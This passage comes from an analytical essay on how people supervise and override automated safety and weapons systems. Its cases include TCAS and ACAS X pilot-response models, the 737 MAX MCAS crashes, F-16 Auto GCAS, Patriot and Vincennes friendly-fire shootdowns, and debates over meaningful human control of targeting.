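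The strict method is too harsh in some cases. Suppose an aircraft is descending at 1,500 feet per minute when the pilot receives a climb advisory. If the pilot waits 5 seconds and then accelerates upward at 0.25 g, exactly as TCAS assumes, the aircraft will still be descending slightly after 8 seconds. A second method, which allows for the aircraft's starting speed, classed 55% of advisories as followed and another 31% as followed weakly. Michalski and Drozdowski think the strict method may count too many opposite responses, and radar delays of several seconds add to the uncertainty.

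Pilots complied least with climb and descend advisories, which usually require the largest change. Compliance never exceeded 33% under either method, even when the researchers looked at 12 or 16 seconds. Pilots also responded incorrectly to more than half of the advisories that strengthened or reversed an earlier one, although there were only a few dozen of these.

Pilots themselves report far fewer failures to follow advisories. EUROCONTROL's *TCAS RA not followed* summarises a survey of 3,800 pilots, who said they had not followed 15% of advisories, most often because they could see the other aircraft. This is probably only part of the explanation, because Michalski and Drozdowski also found poor compliance at high altitudes, where pilots are less likely to see each other in time. Lack of practice may matter more. In *What's going on up there?*, Drozdowski and Michalski (2020) calculated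 a rate of one advisory per 6,567 flight hours, so a pilot who flies 700 hours a year would receive one about every nine years.

Even with this record, EUROCONTROL estimates that TCAS reduces the risk of a mid-air collision by a factor of about five. A late or gentle climb still adds some separation, and many advisories concern aircraft that would have missed each other anyway. The data therefore support TCAS as an extra layer of protection, but not a design that needs every pilot to respond within 5 seconds.

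Pritchett and Fleming (2013), in *Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories*, found that pilots complied fully in 68% of test runs and that a training programme improved their response. Full compliance increased overall when the aircraft flew the advisory automatically, but compliance fell sharply for climbs through the other aircraft's altitude. Airbus offers a function that uses the autopilot and cockpit guidance to help crews follow advisories.

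### Designing warnings for pilots who vary

Designers can also accept that pilots vary and choose warnings accordingly. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) took this approach with ACAS X, its successor to TCAS. In *Collision Avoidance System Optimization with Probabilistic Pilot Response Models* (2011), Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer showed how much a better pilot model could contribute.

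They treated the encounter as a Markov decision process, like the surveillance drone's mission. In their model, a pilot who receives a first advisory has a one-in-six chance of starting to respond immediately, and the same chance every second after that. The probability of a delay of $k$ seconds is

$$P(k) = \left(\frac{5}{6}\right)^k \frac{1}{6}$$

The simulated pilots take an average of 5 seconds to respond to an advisory, which matches the delay assumed in TCAS, but about a third take longer than that and 13% take longer than 10 seconds. If the advisory changes, they have a one-in-four chance each second of responding to the new one. In one version of the model, pilots keep flying the old manoeuvre until they respond to the change. This makes a late reversal dangerous, so the optimised system allows more time for a reversal.

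The system also estimates whether the pilot is complying. Each second, it compares the aircraft's measured vertical speed with the speed expected under each possible response, and updates how likely each response is. Because the Russian jet over Überlingen was descending, the system would have given little weight to the possibility that it would climb.

The software balances collision risk against nuisance warnings by assigning a penalty to each. The penalty is 1 for a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft pass within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. It is 0.01 for a first alert or a reversal, and 0.009 for strengthening an advisory. Leaving aside later changes to the advisory, an immediate alert is worthwhile only if it reduces the chance of a near-collision by more than one percentage point compared with waiting. With a higher alert penalty, the system would wait longer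 and interrupt fewer harmless encounters, but slow pilots would have less time to respond.

In one simulated encounter, the system advised an immediate descent because that had the lowest expected penalty, at 0.044, compared with 0.055 for a climb and 0.046 for no advisory yet. The aircraft passed 441 feet apart vertically. In the same encounter with TCAS, the advice to descend came 6 seconds later and the aircraft had a near-collision.

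Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer then simulated half a million encounters based on recorded air traffic. They compared a system optimised for pilots whose responses vary with one optimised for pilots who always respond after a fixed delay. The table converts some of their results to round numbers of encounters.

| System | Near-collisions per million encounters, variable pilots | Near-collisions per million encounters, fixed-delay pilots | Alerts per thousand encounters |
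|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised for variable pilots | 72 | 59 | 129 |
| Optimised for a fixed delay | 140 | 58 | 115 |
| TCAS | 269 | 113 | 475 |

Planning for variation in pilots' responses roughly halved the number of near-collisions when responses did vary, and made almost no difference when they did not. It produced 14 more alerts per thousand encounters, or about 200 extra alerts for each near-collision avoided. The designers counted one near-collision as equal to 100 alerts, so by their weighting 200 seems too many, although many passengers would accept the extra alerts. Both optimised systems did much better than TCAS and alerted far less often, but they strengthened their advisories about three times as often.

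The simulation probably overestimates how well the new systems would perform. Its pilots respond at varying times but always use the same acceleration, and none of them moves against a first advisory, as many real pilots did over Boston. The simulation also leaves out sensor errors. Its pilots don't become less responsive after repeated false alarms, so it understates the harm that needless warnings can do.

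In practice, pilots' responses to collision avoidance advisories also depend on the encounter. Michalski and Drozdowski found that pilots complied better with climb or descend advisories when the aircraft was already moving in the advised direction. Londner and Moss, in *Bayesian Network Model of Pilot Response to Collision Avoidance System Resolution Advisories*, warn that a model that uses the same response probabilities for every encounter can underestimate collision risk.

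### How MCAS worked on the Boeing 737 MAX

A pilot who ignores TCAS leaves the aircraft on its existing course. Boeing's Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), however, moved the controls itself, so safety depended on the pilots stopping it if it was wrong.

The 737 MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and were mounted further forward and higher. When the wings met the oncoming air at a steep angle, the engines tended to push the nose up, which made the control column lighter to pull than the certification rules allowed. MCAS compensated by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the large tail surface that sets the aircraft's pitch balance, to push the nose down. It operated only when the flaps were retracted and the autopilot was off.

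The original version of MCAS relied on one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If that sensor wrongly gave a high reading, MCAS could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees in a little over 9 seconds. Pilots could interrupt it with the electric trim switches on their control columns, but if the reading was still high 5 seconds after they released the switches, MCAS started again.

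With the flaps retracted, the electric trim switches moved the stabiliser at only about 0.2 degrees per second, so undoing a full MCAS movement took around 12 seconds. If a pilot undid 2 of the 2.5 degrees each time, the stabiliser would be 2 degrees too far nose-down after four cycles, and the pilot would have to pull harder to hold the nose up. Pulling back on the column cut off electric nose-down trim on earlier 737s, but it did not stop MCAS. Boeing had to bypass that protection because MCAS was meant to work while the pilot was pulling.

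On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor reading activated MCAS on Lion Air Flight 610 soon after it left Jakarta. The captain countered it more than 20 times. He then handed control to the first officer, whose shorter trim inputs were not enough to counter it, and the aircraft dived into the Java Sea. On 10 March 2019, another false reading preceded the crash of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, about six minutes after it took off from Addis Ababa. The two crashes killed 346 people (Flight Safety Foundation, *NTSB Urges Changes in Aircraft Design Assessments*, 2019).

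### The pilot response that Boeing assumed

Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise an MCAS fault as runaway trim, a familiar failure in which the stabiliser keeps moving by itself. It also assumed they would counter the movement with the column and trim switches and, if it continued, turn off the stabiliser's electric motor. Flying magazine reported that Boeing left out specific training on MCAS because of this assumption. The Lion Air pilots' manuals did not explain the system either.

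Boeing's assumption about how pilots would respond affected how reliable the hardware had to be. Boeing classed a false MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", a category of failure that may happen up to about once in 100,000 flight hours. The limit for a "catastrophic" failure is about once in a billion hours. The "major" rating made it easier to justify relying on one sensor, but it was valid only if pilots could be trusted to respond.

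Boeing had tested the assumption in a simulator. According to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), Boeing simulated the stabiliser movement that a false MCAS activation would cause, but not the sensor fault behind it. The pilots therefore faced the nose-down movement without the other alerts the fault would cause.

In the accident flights, the faulty sensor also triggered alerts that the two pilots' airspeed and altitude readings disagreed, and the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *NTSB cites competing pilot warnings and flawed safety assumptions* (2019) describes many alarms that "shook, clacked and lit up" in the Ethiopian cockpit. Some of them called for contradictory actions. The normal response to a stall warning is to lower the nose and gain speed, but the real danger was a nose that was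 too low and, later in the Ethiopian flight, too much speed.

*Test Assumptions Faulty During 737 Max Design, Says NTSB* (AIN, 2019) reports that FAA guidance at the time allowed manufacturers to assume how pilots would respond, but gave no clear direction on how to account for several alerts at once. The NTSB recommended better methods for testing such assumptions.

The US House Transportation Committee, which investigated the crashes, found that a Boeing test pilot had needed more than 10 seconds to respond to a false MCAS activation in a simulator in 2012. The pilot judged the result catastrophic. Federal guidance assumed pilots would respond within 4 seconds.

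After the Lion Air crash, the FAA issued an emergency directive reminding crews to use the runaway-trim procedure (FAA, 2021). In an internal analysis in December 2018, three months before the Ethiopian crash, the FAA estimated that the fleet could have as many as 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime without a permanent fix. The House committee reported that, for this estimate, the FAA had assumed that 99 crews in 100 would respond correctly within 10 seconds.

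### An override that needed too much force

Two cutout switches on the centre console stopped MCAS by disconnecting the stabiliser's electric motor, but this also disabled the trim switches on the control columns. On earlier 737s, pilots could disconnect the automatic trim and keep their own electric trim. On the MAX, pilots who used the cutout switches had to move the stabiliser through cables by turning a wheel beside their seats.

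Air loads on the stabiliser can make that wheel very hard to turn. At a given setting, these loads grow roughly with the square of airspeed, so going from 250 to 340 knots increases them by about 85%. Pulling back on the column to hold the nose up adds to the load on the stabiliser's mechanism. Older 737 manuals described how a pilot could briefly stop pulling, let the nose drop and turn the wheel while the load was lower. An aircraft close to the ground may not have enough height to do this.

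According to the Ethiopian investigators' preliminary report (2019), the first MCAS activation moved the stabiliser from 4.6 to 2.1 units, where lower numbers mean more nose-down trim. The captain trimmed back only a little before a second activation moved it to 0.4. He raised it to 2.3 units, and the crew then used the cutout switches, as the procedure required, with the aircraft still badly out of balance. The engines stayed at take-off power, and the speed passed the aircraft's 340-knot limit. The first officer tried the manual trim wheel and told the captain that it was not working.

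After about two and a half minutes of pulling, the crew apparently turned the electric motor back on and made two brief nose-up trim inputs. Five seconds later, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and the pilots could not recover.

### The dispute over the crews' actions

Ethiopian investigators attributed the crash to MCAS in their final report, published in December 2022. The NTSB agreed that MCAS was part of the cause but argued in its comments that the crew could have recovered by following existing procedures. France's accident investigators, who had also taken part in the investigation, similarly criticized the report's treatment of the crew's performance. The crew could have reduced power, and the FAA's directive had advised pilots to use the electric trim to relieve the forces on the control column before switching the trim off.

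Indonesia's final report on the Lion Air crash, published in October 2019, listed nine contributing factors, including Boeing's assumptions about pilots, the reliance on one sensor and the lack of information about MCAS. It also cited weaknesses in the crew's manual flying and coordination, some of which had already appeared in training. The aircraft's sensor had been wrongly calibrated during a repair.

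The same Lion Air aircraft had the same fault the night before. That crew used the cutout switches after several activations and flew on to Jakarta. Recovery was therefore possible, but the crew had an additional pilot in the cockpit to help work out the problem, and an ordinary flight would not have one.

The NTSB found in its 2019 safety report that none of the three crews had responded as Boeing assumed. The report did not settle the argument because, as the NTSB explained at the time, it did not analyse the crews' actions. One of the three crews succeeded, but three are far too few for a reliable error rate. Still, critics of the crews mostly argue about what a skilled crew could have done, whereas a safety assessment depends on how often ordinary crews will do it. Even if the Ethiopian pilots made serious mistakes, the design left them little margin for error.

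### An automatic recovery for fighter pilots

The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) also takes control of the aircraft, and its record is much better. It is designed to prevent crashes in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground. Such crashes account for 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, according to *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024). The pilot may be disoriented, absorbed in a target or unconscious from hard turns, and an unconscious pilot cannot respond to a warning.

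Auto GCAS uses GPS and a digital terrain map to compare the aircraft's predicted path with the ground around it. It starts a recovery "at the last instant" before a crash becomes unavoidable, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Congressional report commends AFRL for life-saving collision avoidance technology*. The system rolls the aircraft upright, pulls up at about 5 g, and then returns control to the pilot. A conscious pilot can cancel the recovery with a paddle switch on the control stick.

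An automatic recovery system needs no allowance for human reaction time, so it can wait until a normal recovery is very unlikely, which reduces needless interventions. For example, an aircraft diving at 45 degrees and 250 metres per second would lose roughly 470 metres of height in a 5 g pull-up, ignoring the time needed to roll upright. A warning that gave the pilot 5 seconds to respond would have to come nearly 900 metres higher, at about 1,350 metres. Fighter pilots often dive through that height on purpose and pull out safely, so many of the warnings would be false alarms.

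According to Air Combat Command, the designers explicitly required the automatic system to activate only when necessary to prevent a ground collision. They ranked avoiding harm and not interfering with the pilot above preventing a crash.

The Air Force began fitting Auto GCAS to F-16s in September 2014. Two F-16 pilots died in separate crashes into the ground that November and December, and the system saved two others within four months of its introduction, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. In May 2016, a trainee from an allied country lost consciousness during a manoeuvre, and the aircraft recovered by itself. Thuloweit's *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor* describes the trainee's later meeting with the engineers and test pilots who had worked on the system.

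Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s, while the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. Both organisations helped to develop the system, but their claims are easier to check than most estimates of accidents prevented, because a recovery leaves flight data and usually a surviving pilot. Both pilot counts exceed an early forecast, reported by DefenceTalk, that the system would save 10 people over the F-16's remaining life.

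The laboratory's claim that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of fatal ground crashes in the F-16 cannot be confirmed from the published counts of saves, because they leave out needless recoveries and crashes that the system failed to prevent. The system's terrain map gives no protection against other aircraft or obstacles missing from the map, and even a perfectly timed recovery fails if the aircraft can no longer climb. In 2016, engineers were still testing fixes for problems found in service, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The developers have since built a companion system to prevent mid-air collisions and are combining the two.

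### Why one automatic override was safer than the other

An automatic override can save aircraft when pilots fail to act, and destroy them when it acts by mistake. Let $\lambda_t$ be the rate of real emergencies in which the pilot does not act in time, and $s$ the chance that the system then saves the aircraft. Let $\lambda_f$ be the rate of false activations, $r$ the chance that the pilot cancels one in time, and $h$ the chance that a false activation causes a crash if nobody cancels it. The system saves more aircraft than it destroys when

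$$\lambda_t\, s > \lambda_f\,(1-r)\,h$$

Auto GCAS has a large benefit because ground crashes were the leading cause of death among F-16 pilots. The harm from a mistaken recovery, $h$, should be small, since the recovery normally points the aircraft upwards and ends after a few seconds. It could still cause a collision in close formation or spoil an attack, so the designers tried hard to keep false activations rare.

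The left-hand side was small for the original MCAS, because Boeing had added the system to correct the aircraft's handling in unusual conditions, not to rescue a pilot who had stopped responding. A false activation pushed the aircraft towards the ground and could repeat indefinitely, so $h$ was close to 1. The outcome then depended almost entirely on $r$, the chance that a crew would recognise the fault among the other alarms and complete the override before the forces became too great.

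Comparing MCAS with the F-16's Auto GCAS is slightly unfair to MCAS, since an airliner cannot make a 5 g recovery and Auto GCAS has a simpler aim. A second angle-of-attack sensor would have made false MCAS activations much rarer. But the number of sensors matters less than it might seem, because both systems can receive bad data, and an F-16 pilot is more likely to survive a false recovery than an airline pilot is to survive a false MCAS activation.

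Boeing's redesign of MCAS made false activations less likely and easier for pilots to counter. According to the FAA, MCAS now compares both angle-of-attack sensors and shuts down for the rest of the flight if they disagree by more than a set amount. It activates only once each time the angle of attack becomes too steep, and it cannot move the stabiliser further than pilots can counteract with the column alone. Crews also train for a false activation in a simulator. They still have to respond to one, but they can keep the aircraft under control by pulling back on the column before they have worked out what has failed.

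## Crews supervising automated air defence and targeting

An air-defence crew has to step in before a missile reaches its target, whereas a pilot can often undo what the automation has done. The best-documented failures involve Patriot, which entered service in 1984 as a US Army system for shooting down aircraft and missiles. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) draws on more than 35 years of work with the system as an engineering psychologist.

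In semi-automatic mode, Patriot's computer tracks and classifies targets but fires only if an operator authorises the shot. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. The operator can also abort a missile in flight.

The Army adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, among friendly aircraft, where misidentification is much more likely. The Army originally told crews not to use the automatic mode. But during the 1991 Gulf War, crews used it against Iraqi ballistic missiles, which arrive too fast for a person to take part in every step, and the Army came to rely on it. Hawley warned against this reliance in an unpublished 1992 paper. He reports that a member of the team that investigated the 2003 shootings told him the paper had predicted everything that happened.

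### A Tornado mistaken for a missile

Early on 23 March 2003, in the first days of the Iraq war, two British Tornado aircraft were returning to their base in Kuwait. A Patriot missile hit the second one at nearly 18,000 feet, just after it began its descent, and killed both crew members. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry.

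Patriot's computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar transmissions. It based this on the aircraft's flight profile and the lack of a reply from its identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment, which answers coded radio queries. The criteria covered many kinds of anti-radiation missile available worldwide, and a descending Tornado met them. The inquiry thought the Army should have set much narrower criteria, based on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

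The crew saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them and had about one minute to decide whether to fire. They queried the track's IFF, received no reply and fired.

The battery crew's IFF check added little, because the computer had already used the missing reply to classify the track as a missile. The aircraft's IFF had a fault, probably a power failure that gave no warning in the cockpit, so the Tornado's crew did not know to follow the procedure for aircraft without IFF. The battery could send encrypted queries but had not loaded the codes for a simpler, unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used. The inquiry concluded that the missing codes made the accident more likely. Loading them might not have saved this aircraft, though, since a power failure could have disabled both modes.

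Information from elsewhere might have helped more, because with a wider view of the airspace the crew would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft whose IFF had failed. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and the crew could reach their headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery. The inquiry calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was working alone, not that the machine was in charge.

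The crew could also have delayed firing, and the inquiry found that the computer would then probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But Patriot crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and their training had not concentrated on recognising false alarms. Firing early makes sense against a real missile, since a late shot may fail, but it leaves less time for the crew to notice that a track is false.

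The crew had complied with their rules of engagement, which allowed them to fire in self-defence at an anti-radiation missile. Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that no single cause was to blame. A person made the final decision to fire, but another crew with the same evidence, training and rules might well have fired too.

### An order that fired the missile

After a Patriot battery shot down the Tornado, commanders wanted someone to double-check targets before the system fired again. According to Hawley, they left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby. The computer could still select a target, but no missile would launch until someone returned a launcher to ready status.

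On 2 April, radar interference produced a false track that the system classified as a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare for a launch, but the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's seeker, searching for a ballistic missile that did not exist, found a US Navy F/A-18 instead, and the pilot died.

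The standby arrangement was meant to add human approval, but the same command both prepared the launcher and approved the shot. The tactical director either did not know this or forgot it under pressure. A separate "fire" command would have removed the ambiguity. As with the 737 MAX's cutout switches, people had to remember a side effect of the override in an emergency.

An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because he had not terminated the engagement after launch. Hawley thought this was unfair and that hindsight had influenced the board's view that the evidence was sufficient. He doubted that the crew even knew their missile was heading for an aircraft.

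### How rare mistakes add up

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, judged Patriot's missile defence in the war a substantial success. Crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and the board counted eight engagements as successful and the ninth as probably successful. Over the same 30 days, however, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

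With so many friendly flights, even a very low error rate matters. Let $F$ be the number of friendly flights, $a$ the chance that Patriot fires at any one of them, and $H$ the number of hostile missiles, all of which it engages. The expected share of engagements that are mistakes is roughly

$$\frac{Fa}{Fa + H}$$

Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft, or about one for every 20,000 flights. But it engaged only nine real missiles, so 18% of its 11 engagements were mistakes. If crews had mistakenly fired on one flight in 1,000, they would have fired at about 41 friendly aircraft, and 82% of engagements would have been mistakes. To keep mistakes to 1% of engagements, crews would have had to fire on only about one friendly flight in 450,000.

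These numbers help explain why crews trusted the system. An operator who approved every shot would have been right nine times out of 11, and most operators would never have seen an error. The calculation assumes that every flight faces the same risk, but an aircraft with a faulty IFF that flies towards a battery is in far more danger than average.

Crews also lacked the information to identify the exceptions. The board found that Patriot batteries, airborne radar aircraft and warships did not reliably share and match their tracks, so a battery could be "very much alone". The encrypted mode of the identification friend or foe (IFF) system had performed poorly, as it had in many earlier exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. In a third incident, the crew of a US aircraft mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy missile site and fired on it.

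### More control for the crew, or better crews

The Defense Science Board recommended more operator oversight and control of Patriot's major actions, with changes to the software, displays and training. The Air Force had already gone further after the F/A-18 was shot down, barring Patriot units from firing without its specific authorisation, even in self-defence. No friendly aircraft were shot down after that, but Iraq also fired no more ballistic missiles, so the rule was never tested against the threat it suited least. Hawley points out that there is often too little time to ask permission to intercept a ballistic missile. In 2017, he wrote that similar restrictions were still in place.

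Hawley doubts that more oversight alone will achieve much, because people are bad at the monitoring it requires. An Army general described the job to him as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". In that minute, an operator has to recover from the decline in attention that long monitoring causes, work out what is happening in a crowded airspace and decide whether the computer is wrong. Hawley concludes that a highly automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automatic, even if its operators are allowed to intervene.

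After the 1991 war, the Army reduced Patriot crews' training and experience levels. Training relied on rote drills, which Hawley thinks made operators as brittle as the software. Since 2003, trainees have practised cases like the two shootings and learned how to question the computer's classification. But by 2017 courses were not substantially longer, and soldiers still moved to other jobs before they became really proficient. In tests of new Patriot software, similar mistakes recurred, especially when events departed from the script.

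Hawley had an interest in showing that his earlier warning was right, and some of his account rests on memory. But the British inquiry and the Defense Science Board agree with him that crews had learned to trust the system too much. He wants to keep automatic mode because too little trust is also dangerous. Operators who insisted on checking each target could be overwhelmed in a large missile attack.

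He proposes that crews work through difficult cases to learn when to trust the system. This is sensible, but it takes years of practice that armies have been unwilling to fund. A cheaper improvement is to give the operator evidence that the computer has not used, such as the air traffic picture that the crew that shot down the Tornado lacked.

### USS Vincennes

Correct data from an automated system does not help a crew that misreads it. On 3 July 1988, the US cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when it shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system had correctly recorded the airliner climbing, but crew members told the captain that it was descending towards the ship. They also linked it to a transponder code associated with Iranian F-14 fighters, although the airliner was sending a civilian code.

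The captain authorised the launch. The US Navy's inquiry found that he had decided less than four minutes after first learning of a possible threat. It suggested that stress had led crew members to unconsciously distort the data to fit the attack they expected. The captain of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, later wrote that he had judged the same aircraft not to be a threat.

More human control would not by itself have prevented the Vincennes shooting, because people already made the decision to fire. The crew needed a check on their own interpretation, which an alert that the aircraft was climbing might have provided. Instead, operators had to compare successive altitude readings on the ship's displays during a battle. *Machine Failing* (2024) cites both the Vincennes and the Patriot shootings as accidents to which flaws in procurement and software development contributed. For the Vincennes,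 that seems fairer than blaming the crew alone, but frightened operators might still not have believed better displays.

### More recent friendly fire

On 22 December 2024, the US Navy cruiser USS Gettysburg fired on two of the Navy's own F/A-18s as they returned to the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. It shot down one, whose crew survived. The other crew watched a missile fall into the sea, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. The ships had entered the Red Sea only a week earlier, and Yemen's Houthi forces had just attacked them with drones and cruise missiles.

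The Navy has a verbal override for this situation, the code word "Bittersweet", which warns that a target may be friendly. Seck (2025) reports in *Five minutes of chaos* that commanders saw what was happening too late to use it.

Navy investigators called the shooting entirely avoidable in a 152-page report published in December 2025. Seck describes a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment. Janes quotes the Navy's finding that too little joint training, poor cohesion across the strike group and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser also contributed. Forceful backup is the Navy's term for speaking up firmly when a colleague seems to be making a mistake. Overriding a colleague in this way takes practice and time, as overriding a machine does.

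A larger incident in 2026 offers less evidence about overriding automated defences. Three US F-15Es went down over Kuwait on 2 March, during attacks by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones, and all six crew members ejected safely. CENTCOM blamed Kuwaiti air defences in *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026). AVweb's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es* cited later reports, which US officials had not confirmed, that a Kuwaiti fighter had probably fired the missiles. If so, a pilot chose the targets, and the case is mainly about recognising friendly aircraft.

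### Knowledge of AI and reliance on its advice

Accident investigations do not show how often people accept wrong advice, because they rarely cover the occasions when someone rejected it. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested this in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024) by asking 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Participants gave an answer, received advice that they believed came from either a human analyst or an AI system, and could then change their answer.

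People with the least background in AI were slightly inclined to reject the AI's advice. Those who knew a little were the most prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among people with the most knowledge and experience. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern with the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with limited skill overestimate their ability. Reliance on the AI also varied with task difficulty and people's confidence in their own judgement.

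If the same pattern holds for soldiers, a short introduction to AI could make some operators worse by replacing their wariness with trust they have not learned to limit. That would support Hawley's case for long training on difficult examples. But the experiment is only suggestive, because the participants were members of the public who were not responsible for anyone's life. Horowitz and Kahn also measured participants' knowledge rather than assigning it, so something else about the better-informed participants may explain part of the difference. To test the effect of training, researchers would have to give similar soldiers different amounts of it and then show them the same wrong advice.

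### Approving targets that a machine has selected

Software can also suggest targets for attacks planned in advance. In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine that Israel had used a system called Lavender to identify suspected militants in Gaza. His sources, six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers, said that the system had marked up to 37,000 people at one point and that the military knew it was wrong in about 10% of cases. One officer said he had spent about 20 seconds on each target, mostly to confirm that the person was a man.

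The Israeli military denied this account. It said it did not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was one, and described the software as a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It also said analysts had to examine each target independently and verify that it met the definitions in international law and military directives. Outsiders cannot easily settle the dispute, because the officers were anonymous and the relevant records are secret.

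A 20-second approval time does not by itself show how good the review was. Another analyst might already have spent days checking the evidence, and someone could spend an hour on a file and learn nothing if everything in it came from the system under review. The check the officer described is more worrying than the time it took. Confirming that a target is a man catches only the errors in which the system has picked out a woman or a child's phone, and does not show whether the man is a militant.

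Suppose that a system is wrong in 10% of cases, and that reviewers reject a fraction $q$ of the wrong targets but none of the correct ones. The share of wrong targets among those they approve is

$$\frac{0.1(1-q)}{1-0.1q}$$

If reviewers catch none of the errors, 10% of approved targets are wrong. If they catch half, about 5% are, and if they catch nine in ten, about 1%. Spending more time on each review lowers these percentages only if it raises $q$, the share of errors caught.

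If the officers' account is right, each name could have been checked for longer. Checking 37,000 names for 20 seconds each takes about 206 hours. At 20 minutes each, it takes about 12,300 hours, or a year's work for six or seven people. A large army could spare that many people, although finding reliable evidence about each person could take much longer. Unlike the Patriot crews, who had a minute because a missile seemed to be coming, planners of this kind of attack can often wait.

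An army could also measure the quality of reviews directly by mixing files with known errors among the real ones in an exercise and counting how many of these the reviewers reject. A low count would show that approval had become a formality. If reviewers rejected most of the flawed files, the army would have a better answer to critics than a list of procedures.

In Military Times in March 2026, Mikey Dickerson, founder of the US Digital Service, a government technology unit, argued that a person whose only job is to approve a machine's actions is a design failure, not a safeguard. His example was the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine of the 1980s. It often stopped with obscure error messages, so its operators got used to pressing a key to continue, dozens or hundreds of times a day. When the software failed, pressing the same key delivered massive overdoses. The machine had six overdose accidents,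 three of them fatal.

Dickerson's example shows how repeated approval becomes meaningless when most warnings are harmless and operators cannot see what is wrong. His claim that illusory oversight is worse than none may be true when an operator's presence persuades designers to leave out other protection, as seems to have happened with the Therac-25. But the claim is too broad, because removing a reviewer who catches even one error in ten does not make an otherwise identical system safer.

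### Control of each attack, or command of the mission

When approval becomes a formality, crews lack what is usually called "meaningful human control". Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, trace the term to a 2013 report on British weapons by the campaign group Article 36. The term soon became central to UN discussions, but governments have never agreed on a definition, and the United States has criticised it as subjective.

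One of the more practical definitions of meaningful control that Liu and Xu describe requires people to make informed choices in time to influence the system and prevent harm. By this standard, the crew that fired on the Tornado lacked meaningful control. They had a minute to decide whether to give the firing command, but too little information to make an informed choice. The tactical director in the F/A-18 case also lacked it, because he did not foresee what his order would do. For high-risk uses, including autonomous weapons, Liu and Xu want the machine only to support a person, who makes the final decision.

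Applying that rule to every shot would make Patriot much less useful against a large ballistic missile attack. Supporters could answer that the greatest danger comes from attacks on people, not from intercepting missiles. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people or that humans cannot meaningfully control, and to restrict the rest. Such a distinction would allow automatic defence against ballistic missiles, but it depends on the system being able to tell a missile from a piloted aircraft, which Patriot twice failed to do.

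In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) propose giving up human control of individual actions. They argue that meaningful human control assumes machines with little autonomy and people who micromanage them. Their alternative borrows from mission command, in which a commander sets an operation's purpose, limits and acceptable risk, and trusts subordinates to choose how to carry it out. They use Australian military doctrine, in which command includes responsibility, authority and accountability, while control is narrower and concerns how subordinates carry out orders.

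The proposal suits a commander with too many machines to watch each one, much as a remote operator cannot watch every robotaxi. Its weakness is that mission command relies on subordinates who understand the commander's purpose and notice when an order no longer serves it. Hepworth and colleagues judge that machines meet several of its principles only in some contexts. In Patriot's automatic mode, for example, people had set the rules of engagement and the classification criteria in advance, and the machine applied the criteria exactly, but a human subordinate might have questioned why an Iraqi anti-radiation missile was descending towards a coalition air base.

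### Testing before use

If operators cannot reliably correct a weapon in battle, its designers could be required to prove its performance beforehand. Missy Cummings argued for this in a 2019 article that proposed replacing meaningful human control with "meaningful human certification". She reasoned that people make many targeting mistakes under stress, so a weapon that rigorous tests show to be better than a person may save lives.

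Certification lets people make their judgements when nobody is tired or under attack, but it is hard to test enough of the situations that matter. In the earlier calculation, Patriot could fire at no more than about one in 450,000 friendly flights if mistakes were to stay at 1% of engagements. By a standard statistical rule, showing this with 95% confidence would take about three times that many flights without an error, or 1.35 million, which is 33 times as many as the coalition flew during the war. Simulation can supply that many trials, but it can include only the failures that its designers think of, and someone would have had to imagine radar interference, a battery in automatic mode and an ambiguous order all occurring together.

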